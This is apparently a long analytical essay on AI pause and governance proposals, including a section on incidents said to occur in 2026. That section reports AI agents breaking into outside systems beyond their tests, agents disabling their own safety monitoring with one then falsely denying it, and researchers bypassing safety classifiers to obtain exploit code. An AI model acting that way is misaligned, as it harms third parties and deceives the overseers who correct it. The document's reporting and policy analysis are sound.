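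Readable reasoning may be one of these inefficient methods, and Davidson agrees that making it practical is a serious advantage of hardware growth. But he argues that researchers will eventually have to learn how to align systems whose reasoning people cannot read, unless the world bans such systems forever. Under Plan A, very capable AIs with readable reasoning would do that work while a large stockpile of chips existed. Under his alternative, less capable AIs would help people do it, and there would be less danger if the deal failed.

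Better algorithms would also reach secret projects more easily than chips would. Davidson would limit this by strengthening security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale or on specialised hardware. The same Forethought reader doubts that governments could control software progress at all, because nobody can predict when someone will discover a much more efficient way for AI to learn.

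Davidson argues mainly for keeping options open. A world that froze hardware first could still build data centres later if it found that it could verify and destroy them reliably, whereas one that built them first would have to destroy extremely valuable property if it found that it could not. Kokotajlo says his own plan is reversible because countries can destroy chips but not ideas. That is physically true, but it depends on governments being willing to destroy the chips, and he accepts that they might not be. Davidson's alternative therefore seems safer if the deal is likely to fail, but Plan A seems safer while the deal lasts.

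A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes a similar scheme, "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of computing power to slow progress in algorithms. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Another commenter would go much further and dismantle the industry that makes advanced chips. Governments would destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and the machines that print the finest circuits, and would disperse the engineers. The commenter expects that if the deal then failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time for a new agreement. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if everybody else had stopped. The commenter answered that such chips mostly fail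 after about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that a superintelligence would have fewer robots and data centres to seize.

### When the objection is strong

How much the stockpile matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without any deal. Davidson gives two extreme cases. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster can add at most one percentage point to that risk. But if the risk of extinction is 10% and a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent an explosion, a stockpile could cause one.

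The two cases imply very different answers to how reliable a deal has to be. Suppose the risk is 5% if the deal lasts. The table uses Davidson's 99% and 10% and an intermediate case, with invented figures for the risk after a breakdown:

| Risk with no deal | Risk after a breakdown | The deal reduces risk if the chance of a breakdown is below |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
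| 10% | 50% | 11% |

Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain should accept Plan A even if it will probably fail. This holds even if the deal itself is dangerous. A 50% risk while the deal lasts lowers the threshold in the top row only to 98%. Someone who thinks the default risk is 10% should want to be almost 90% sure that the deal will hold, and few international agreements are that reliable.

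The objection also depends on what limits AI progress. If the main limit is chips, a compute stockpile removes it. If algorithms matter more, extra chips add less danger, but an intelligence explosion might be fast even with existing chips, and a secret project would need fewer of them. Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A, because he thinks the world will have to slow AI down at some point and that the safety benefits of more computing power might outweigh the dangers he describes.

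## How near-human systems were governed in 2026

Plan A and Davidson's alternative both assume that people can keep near-human-level AI under control for years. The events of 2026 provide some evidence about this assumption, although they involved weaker systems than Plan A would eventually allow. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models they considered dangerous, an American order led Anthropic to switch off its best models for everyone, and AI agents from both companies broke into other people's computers.

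### Anthropic's two releases

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, through Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg Law's "Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks" (2026), the company warned that the model might enable cyberattacks if software makers could not test it against their own defences first. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

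Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly this came after April, when the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The public model, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted one, Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable 5 and pass those about hacking, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to an older, weaker model.

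At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside researchers competing for a bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way past the classifiers and did not find one, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing such techniques completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. To help with this, it now keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days.

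Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same abilities, so a capability ceiling based on tests of the underlying model would have permitted both or banned both. Anthropic instead controlled who could use which abilities, and the public got most of the benefit. A legislature could treat human-level AI in the same way. But classifiers of this kind protect against misuse by customers. They do much less to stop a model from doing something dangerous on its own during testing, when the company has often switched them off.

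### What the US government did

On 2 June Donald Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licences for developing or releasing models.

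Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls. The Commerce Department applied them to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring every foreign national from using the models, even inside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

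Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the model's removal from the market to work by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is correct, the government had removed the most capable model from the market for something that much weaker models on sale could also do.

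Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The dispute was not about alignment as the term is usually used in AI safety, which is whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend.

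The June dispute shows how much a rule depends on an agreed measure. Anthropic observed that the industry has no common way to judge how serious a bypass is, so governments have no common standard for when to act. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A bypass would score higher if it helped attackers much more than existing tools do, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to discover. The comparison with existing tools might have settled the dispute in a day. Officials enforcing a limit at human-level AI would face similar disputes about far broader abilities.

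In the same month, White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed and, according to Reuters, shared the partners' details with the authorities. OpenAI assessed the model as below "Critical", the top level of hacking risk on the company's scale. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not complete one, according to Fortune. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and by 8 July the administration had lifted the restrictions, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

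These interventions show that a government can take an AI product away from millions of people almost at once, and that companies will comply even when the written policy is voluntary. They provide little evidence about enforcing a line between human-level AI and superintelligence, because they restricted only who could use a finished model. Anthropic and OpenAI could still train new systems and use them internally. The restrictions were also short. The longest was Anthropic's own, at nine weeks, while Plan A's limit would have to last for years during which every company could profit by exceeding it.

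In August, OpenAI came closer to limiting development itself. On 7 August it paused parts of its work on the model that became GPT-6 Astra, after internal tests found that the model had crossed the Critical threshold for hacking (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). On 18 August it said it would slow down while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily. The announcement followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. But the model was still on track for a wide release, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181*, and OpenAI released it in September.

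Outside testing supported the Critical rating. In "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. OpenAI had put the model on sale within two months of rating it Critical, the company's highest category of hacking risk. As with Fable 5, the model on sale still had its hacking ability, so the public's safety depended on the safeguards.

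### The Medicare breach and other incidents

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026). In one June case, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

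For at least two months, Australian officials could not investigate the breach themselves or decide whether to warn anybody. That is as long as the gap AI Futures forecasts between top-expert AI and superintelligence. The American measures of that summer would not have helped, because none required a developer to tell a foreign government what its agent had done.

Such a delay can happen because a company keeps quiet about an incident or because it has not noticed it. A legal deadline for reporting helps only in the first case. Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to notice every incident. In July the company searched about 141,000 records of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had accessed outsiders' systems without permission. The search had missed a set of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment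 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic had therefore taken about seven months to learn that its own model had broken into a real system. It then searched roughly 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Plan A would also have AIs check other AIs' work, and here that method worked on a very large scale, though only after the incidents had happened. In all four cases, an outside company had built the test, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

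Government testers had trouble too. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's safeguards against hacking turned off and internet access deliberately turned on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in such tests.

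Later in October, OpenAI described two recent and more troubling cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026) that the company thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

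The 19 incidents are those that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so the figure is not a reliable total or a rate. A company that looked less carefully would have a shorter list. Publication is a good sign, since it let outsiders examine what went wrong. None of the incidents at OpenAI or elsewhere was a catastrophe, but they happened at two of the leading developers and at a government institute that exists to test AI safely, so one organisation's carelessness cannot explain them all.

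### METR's reason for thinking the risk was low

Anthropic periodically publishes its own estimate of the danger its models pose. In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that a model with unintended goals does serious damage, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the company disclosed that unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody monitored them.

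In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also considers it "very unlikely" that they have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards for the situation where they would matter most. If such misalignment existed, it thinks they would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

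METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. They agreed as a best guess that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

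A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what this implies for a line at human level. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable of causing one, and to get past the safeguards. The chance of a catastrophe is then the product of the three:

| Situation | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited model | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
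| Much more capable model | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Much more capable model, with better alignment and safeguards | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |

The low figure in the top row comes almost entirely from the model's limited abilities. When those improve, the risk rises fiftyfold although nothing else has changed. To bring it back down, developers in this example would have to make misalignment ten times rarer and cut the failure rate of their safeguards to a fifth. Even that may not be enough, because a more capable model is probably also better at getting past safeguards.

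If METR is right, the safety record of 2026 cannot be assumed to hold for human-level AI. A law that permitted such systems would allow developers to give up the main protection that has kept the risk low. That protection might disappear even before AI reaches human level, because a model could become good at acting covertly while it still lagged behind people in other areas. Supporters of Plan A can fairly reply that their plan relies on better safeguards than today's, but METR's finding suggests that those safeguards would have to be much better.

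This was a fairly light review of a single company, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected to work under different terms in future. For the assessment it published in November, METR already had far more access and the right to tell readers when a finding depended on redacted evidence. These improvements in oversight still depend on a contract with the company under review. A legislature that wanted to rely on such reviews would have to give the reviewer those rights by law.

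### Doubts inside the companies

The models that METR reviewed in October were already old. On 24 November, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

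OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Employees' fears are weaker evidence than test results, and people who work on safety may be more worried than their colleagues. But these employees know more about the unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies, and many would lose money if their employers slowed down. In its response, Anthropic also identifies the main gap in the government's approach. If officials strictly control releases but not development, a company has an incentive to keep its best model to itself and use it for AI research. The Sanders–Casar bill would close this gap by counting internal use as deployment.

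### The case that institutions can keep up

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, are more optimistic about governing advanced AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress will. Two of them made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term allows for enormous effects.

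Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but patients will still have to wait years for clinical trials. They would ask whether trials could be made faster and more efficient, and they criticise people who defend existing institutions exactly as they are. Their view supports stable governance because a regulator who has years to watch a technology spread can see harm early and correct mistakes. Their optimism is conditional, since they think institutions need serious reform to keep doing their job.

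They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on restricting them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand AI's harms, the most neglected defence. Part of Trump's order fits this approach by telling agencies to set up a clearing house, with the AI industry's voluntary help, to find software vulnerabilities and distribute repairs. These repairs protect people from every hacking model, including those whose developers ignore the rules. Project Glasswing similarly gave defenders a head start.

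Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously but doubt it is as close as most forecasts suggest. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks where success is easy to check and its abilities on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat these tests regularly with better models, which could give regulators the early warning they need.

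Their argument is strong for harms that depend on institutions adopting AI, because a hospital or bank takes time to adopt it and can stop using it if something goes wrong. The government's handling of Fable 5 also suggests that institutions can move quickly when they have to. People governed near-human AI tolerably well for a few weeks at a time, with models of limited ability.

The argument from slow adoption is weaker where AI acts directly. The agent that breached the Medicare portal could act without Australia adopting it, and slow human institutions made matters worse because the government learned about the breach so late. Slow adoption also doesn't restrain AI research inside a company that can give its newest model to its staff immediately. Kapoor and colleagues could be right that AI is still weak at open-ended research, and Epoch's tests support them, but METR's assessment of Anthropic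 suggests that AI development can already speed up while the rest of society changes slowly.

A government could plausibly manage how people use human-level AI for years through restricted access, filters and better defences. Preventing companies from building more capable AI is a separate task, which only the companies themselves attempted in 2026, and only briefly. To provide evidence that a human-level system can be controlled, an assessor would have to assume that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried, and still find the risk low because of its alignment and safeguards. METR did not reach that conclusion about the models of July 2026, and the companies have since built more powerful ones.

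## Stopping before human level: the case for an early pause and MIRI's draft treaty

If governments cannot reliably stop companies at human-level AI, they could try to stop them sooner. The blogger Michael Dickens makes this case in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (July 2026). He would call an AI human-level if it could do most jobs at least as well as skilled people, a stricter standard than matching the median person.

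People who would rather wait until human level to pause usually say that AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before then, and that human-level AI would help with safety research. Dickens mostly doesn't dispute these claims, but argues that a pause will be harder to achieve at human level than now, even if human level would be the better point to pause.

### Why waiting could make a pause harder

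Dickens first argues that human-level AI would be extremely valuable, so companies would be tempted to keep going and their lobbyists would fight a pause harder. A commenter asks how a stock-market listing would affect the chances of a pause. Presumably it would give many more investors a reason to oppose one. However, a pause at human level would let companies keep selling what they had already built, as they do under Plan A, so they would lose only the profits from the next step. Those profits might be even larger, but people usually fight harder for income they already have.

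He next argues that an AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure and AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable results. The evidence from 2026 fits this. METR tentatively attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's help, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for alignment research.

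The same help would make secret projects smaller. If one person with the latest model can do AI research that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors have much less to find. The effect would be weaker if the experiments needed many chips, because a data centre is harder to hide than a lone researcher.

Dickens also doubts a plan in which a responsible developer stays ahead of its rivals and uses its lead to do safety work at the last minute. At that point, the company would have to choose between continuing, which might cause a disaster, and stopping, which would certainly reduce its profit. A competitor might cause the disaster even if the company stopped. He expects this pressure to distort the company's judgement of the risk.

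Finally, human-level AI would change the economy and society in ways nobody can foresee, and a plan for a pause would have to survive those changes. In the *AI 2040* scenario, for example, most Americans have lost their jobs by about the time the long stop begins.

Dickens himself offers a counterargument, that the public already dislikes AI and that anger over lost jobs could create enough support for a pause to outweigh the economic pressure against it. He hopes this is right, but does not think it justifies waiting. Employers take time to replace staff after AI becomes able to do the work, so the anger could peak after developers had passed human level. Voters might also ask for a share of the profits instead of a pause.

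### Whether a first pause makes a second easier

Dickens was adding to a short essay by Katja Grace, who is known for her surveys of AI researchers. Grace wrote it while the American export controls on Claude Fable 5 were still in force. She thinks an early pause is at least as likely to make a later one easier as to use up a limited capacity to pause, which some people want society to save for when it matters most. Governments would have built the machinery for pausing, and the public, which she thinks feels powerless over AI, would have seen that institutions can change the course of AI. She also argues that development continues while a government works to stop it, so a government that waits until the last safe moment to act will stop it too late.

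One commenter replied that the controls on Fable 5 showed how quickly the American government can act. In an emergency, the commenter argued, it could tell the largest companies to stop developing new models before it had worked out the details, which might achieve 80% of a proper pause. Another expected a much longer process, in which supporters would have to win over policymakers and the public, governments would negotiate and probably fail the first time, and an eventual agreement might take effect two years after signing.

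These commenters have different kinds of pause in mind. A country can order a pause quickly, but the pause lasts only as long as the country's lead. The essay *Stop AI Now* says that a pause by one country "expires" after a few months or, with luck, a few years. An international pause could last longer, but it takes longer to set up, so Grace's point about delay fully applies to it.

A commenter objected to her claim about practice by pointing to the 2020 pandemic, when many countries tried emergency measures on a huge scale and did not obviously become more willing to use them again. People who had accepted such measures in the abstract disliked them once they experienced them, and opponents had years to organise. Others replied that lockdowns disrupted almost everybody's life, while few people would notice a pause in AI research. They added that the American programme to speed up vaccines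 had left lessons for the next pandemic.

The pandemic comparison probably favours pausing early. Today a halt to new training would leave existing products in place and mainly affect AI companies, their investors and suppliers. Once human-level AI is part of most people's work, a halt might feel much more like a lockdown. But even if an early pause worked, the risk might seem low throughout, and critics could then say the pause had achieved nothing. One commenter gave about even odds that an early pause would help a later one. Another feared that a new regulator would never let development resume, and gave nuclear power as an example.

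The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests a first step that people on both sides of this dispute could accept. In its April 2026 *Summary* of its AI governance research, MIRI proposes that governments build an "off switch", meaning the legal, technical and institutional means to halt AI development everywhere. They could do this before agreeing that a halt is necessary. MIRI expects the work to take years and warns that there may be no harmless disaster beforehand to persuade everyone. Someone who wanted to stop at human level would need the same off switch, ready before AI reached that level.

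### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The treaty's purpose is to prevent superintelligence, but it aims to halt progress earlier, before anyone builds a human-level system that could automate AI research.

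The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would never have to apply that definition, because the treaty would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Like Anthony Aguirre's prohibition of general AI, it relies heavily on limits on computing power.

Training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, except for uses that the coalition considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. For models that existed before the treaty, the limit on further training would be 10²³ operations.

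These limits are very low. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar bill would pause development, and about a twentieth of the outside estimates for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues count as close to the best of August 2025, used about 3 × 10²⁴. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them, since many were free to download and nobody could recall them.

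Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards might be too late. They therefore chose a level at which they expect models built with 2025 algorithms to be harmless, with room for algorithms to improve, though they call their figures guesses.

A low limit also makes the treaty easier to verify. With current methods, the chips in a training run have to exchange data much faster than chips that only run a finished model. Inspectors could therefore connect a data centre's chips with slow cables, which would let it serve customers but not train anything large. It is much harder to check that a permitted model is not doing forbidden work, such as AI research, because inspectors have to know what the model is being used for. Inspectors can largely avoid this problem as long as every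 permitted model is too weak to do that work.

The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored site. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly groups of different sizes could reach the limit, and when inspectors should have registered them:

| H100 chips in the group | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registering it |
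|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the coalition's leaders calling for an inspection. For all but the largest hidden groups of chips, inspectors would arrive at about the time the group could finish a forbidden training run, or a little before. A group of 100,000 chips could break the limit within an afternoon, but the resulting model would be only slightly over it. To exceed the limit a thousandfold, the same chips would have to run for almost four months, in buildings that satellites can easily see.

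A treaty with a wide safety margin can still work despite late detection, drawn-out arguments between governments and some cheating. If the limit were set at the level of top experts, the AI Futures forecast implies that superintelligence would follow about two months after AI reached it. The operator of a permitted system might also exceed the limit without training anything, by running more copies.

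### What could use up the margin

Better algorithms would reduce the margin even if nobody broke the rules. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would match what takes 10²⁴ now. Sixteen H100s, which the treaty leaves unmonitored, can do a run of 10²² in a week. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, the same gain would take about two years.

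Officials could respond to steady progress by lowering the limits every year, though eventually they would have to monitor home computers. But progress can also jump, possibly without warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result about sevenfold, nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It restricts research on better methods for training general AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips, but not research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few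 hundred may be essential. They dislike restricting research, but argue that a limit on chips alone would let AI improve through software.

The research ban is probably the weakest part of the treaty. A large secret laboratory would leave traces, but a handful of people could develop a new method on ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban might still slow progress a great deal, since most researchers obey the law and want to publish, but nobody could verify that the research had stopped.

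Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that advances in AI capabilities or development methods "could hurt its efficacy". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat the warning in the version of the proposal that a conference published in July 2026.

Those advances have already used up some of the margin. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run at the limit in December 2026 would achieve as much as a run of more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP did when the draft was written, which is roughly what DeepSeek-V3 used. Officials could fix that by lowering the limit, but the models companies have built since the draft would be harder to deal with. The draft lets existing models keep running partly because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of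 superintelligence much. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 suggests that some models now can.

Governments that signed the treaty today would therefore have to lock away the strongest models or monitor what people did with them. Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid monitoring because it requires more invasive controls. The limit on further training would not solve this either, since users can sometimes get much better work from an old model just by giving it better instructions. In a footnote, Dickens grants that AI may already have reached human level by the time governments are ready to pause "ASAP".

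The draft partly addresses Davidson's worry about a stockpile of AI chips, because the coalition could cap yearly production. But existing chips would remain, so a country that broke the treaty could still move fairly quickly. Scher and colleagues considered destroying them, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but decided that the benefits of current AI were worth a shorter warning time.

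### Losing the help of more capable AI

The main argument for a later stop is that better AI would make the pause more productive. Researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones and use them for alignment research. People who hold this view argue that a pause before 2020 would have achieved little, because alignment researchers had no general language model to study and relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Some therefore prefer a conditional pause, in which development stops once tests show that a model has dangerous abilities. They expect wider support for that, because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing and most people agree that a company should not build a system it knows to be very dangerous.

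*Stop AI Now* replies that such a plan works only if somebody knows where the danger begins, governments stop before reaching it, and nobody disables the means of stopping in the meantime. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of being met, the plan would work about a third of the time. The 70% is only an example. A cautious government could improve the odds by setting its tests well below the suspected danger, but the more caution it added, the closer it would come to an early stop.

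Scher and colleagues accept that automated alignment research might work if developers were much more careful than they are today, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. The first human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and systems strong enough to solve it would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to align those first systems, or get honest work out of misaligned ones, and it would be difficult to be sure they had done either.

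Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is less pessimistic about the companies' plans but has a similar worry about evidence. In an interview that Reed (2026) summarises for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving says the plans might work, but there is no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI passes human level. A method tested on human-level AI could fail on the first system that people can no longer check. A later pause would give researchers better models to test, but it would not remove this gap in the evidence.

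How much AI help with safety research an early stop gives up also depends on the year it happens. In a discussion under *AI risk timelines 10 chance by year X should be the headline*, one commenter is fairly confident that AI could make practical safety research at least ten times as productive while adding no more than 1% a year to the risk of catastrophe. Another agrees that this is feasible but says it would surely require a pause at about the current level, because the risk is rising much faster than that on the present course. On this view, an early pause is compatible with getting AI help, most of which could come from models that already exist.

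That is easier to believe now than when MIRI wrote its draft. A treaty that left the models of late 2026 running would give alignment researchers a system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. However, alignment research has few automatic checks like those that confirmed the proof. Today's models may help a lot with programming and experiments but only a little with the questions that matter most.

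A research ban could also hinder the alignment research it is meant to allow time for. Many techniques that make models follow instructions more reliably also make them more useful, and officials might classify those techniques as forbidden improvements. The draft allows exceptions, including for safety evaluations, but its coalition would have to decide case by case which alignment research was safe to permit.

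### The cost of waiting

An early stop would probably have to be long, because more problems would be left to solve. Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that could last decades, ending once the alignment field has a record of solving its problems over many years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom objects to long delays. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day and aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

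In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it, assuming medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%. But the model compares launching now with never launching, and supporters of a pause mostly want to launch later and more safely.

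Bostrom's assumptions can also be used to compare launching now with waiting. Suppose the risk today is 50%. A delay lets researchers reduce it, but some people die before the launch. If the few extra years of ordinary life are ignored, waiting benefits the average living person only if the risk falls far enough:

| Delay | Chance of living until the launch | Risk has to fall from 50% to below |
|---|---|---|
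| 1 year | 98% | 49% |
| 5 years | 88% | 43% |
| 10 years | 78% | 36% |
| 20 years | 61% | 18% |
| 30 years | 47% | No reduction is enough |

If the initial risk were 10%, a delay of more than about four years would not be worthwhile, even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe. In Bostrom's fuller models, too, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

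Bostrom's recommendation requires that developers be able to stop at AGI, which Dickens doubts, and Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. His simplest model, on which the table above is based, leaves out medical progress made without superintelligence, which he considers separately. The draft treaty would allow AI built for specific medical uses, which could reduce the harm of a long halt by lowering the death rate.

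The result depends most on whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today. For them, extinction is little worse than everyone dying at about the same time from other causes. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse than a delay, and Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

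## Prohibiting general AI outright: Keep the Future Human

Bostrom's case against a long halt assumes that most of the benefits people would be waiting for require superintelligence. The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks people could have nearly all the benefits of AI without superintelligence or AGI. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) makes the fullest case for prohibiting AGI itself. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, but he presents the essay as his own opinion. In an endorsement on the Keep the Future Human campaign page *We must not build AI to replace humans*, Stuart Russell reduces the argument to three points: creating AGI is suicidal, people are doing it for the enormous benefits they expect, and they can get those benefits without it.

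### The argument from AGI to superintelligence

Much of the argument was already in Aguirre's *Close the Gates* (2024), a revision of an essay he first posted in 2023. In its 2025 form it runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI could do AI research, including the design of better chips, software and neural networks.
2. Competition would push people to use it that way. Developers want profit and power, and their customers cannot afford to fall behind.
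3. Nothing about the human level would stop the improvement, so superintelligence would follow.
4. Nobody could control a superintelligence, and people would no longer decide what happened to them.
5. Governments should therefore stop developers before AGI.

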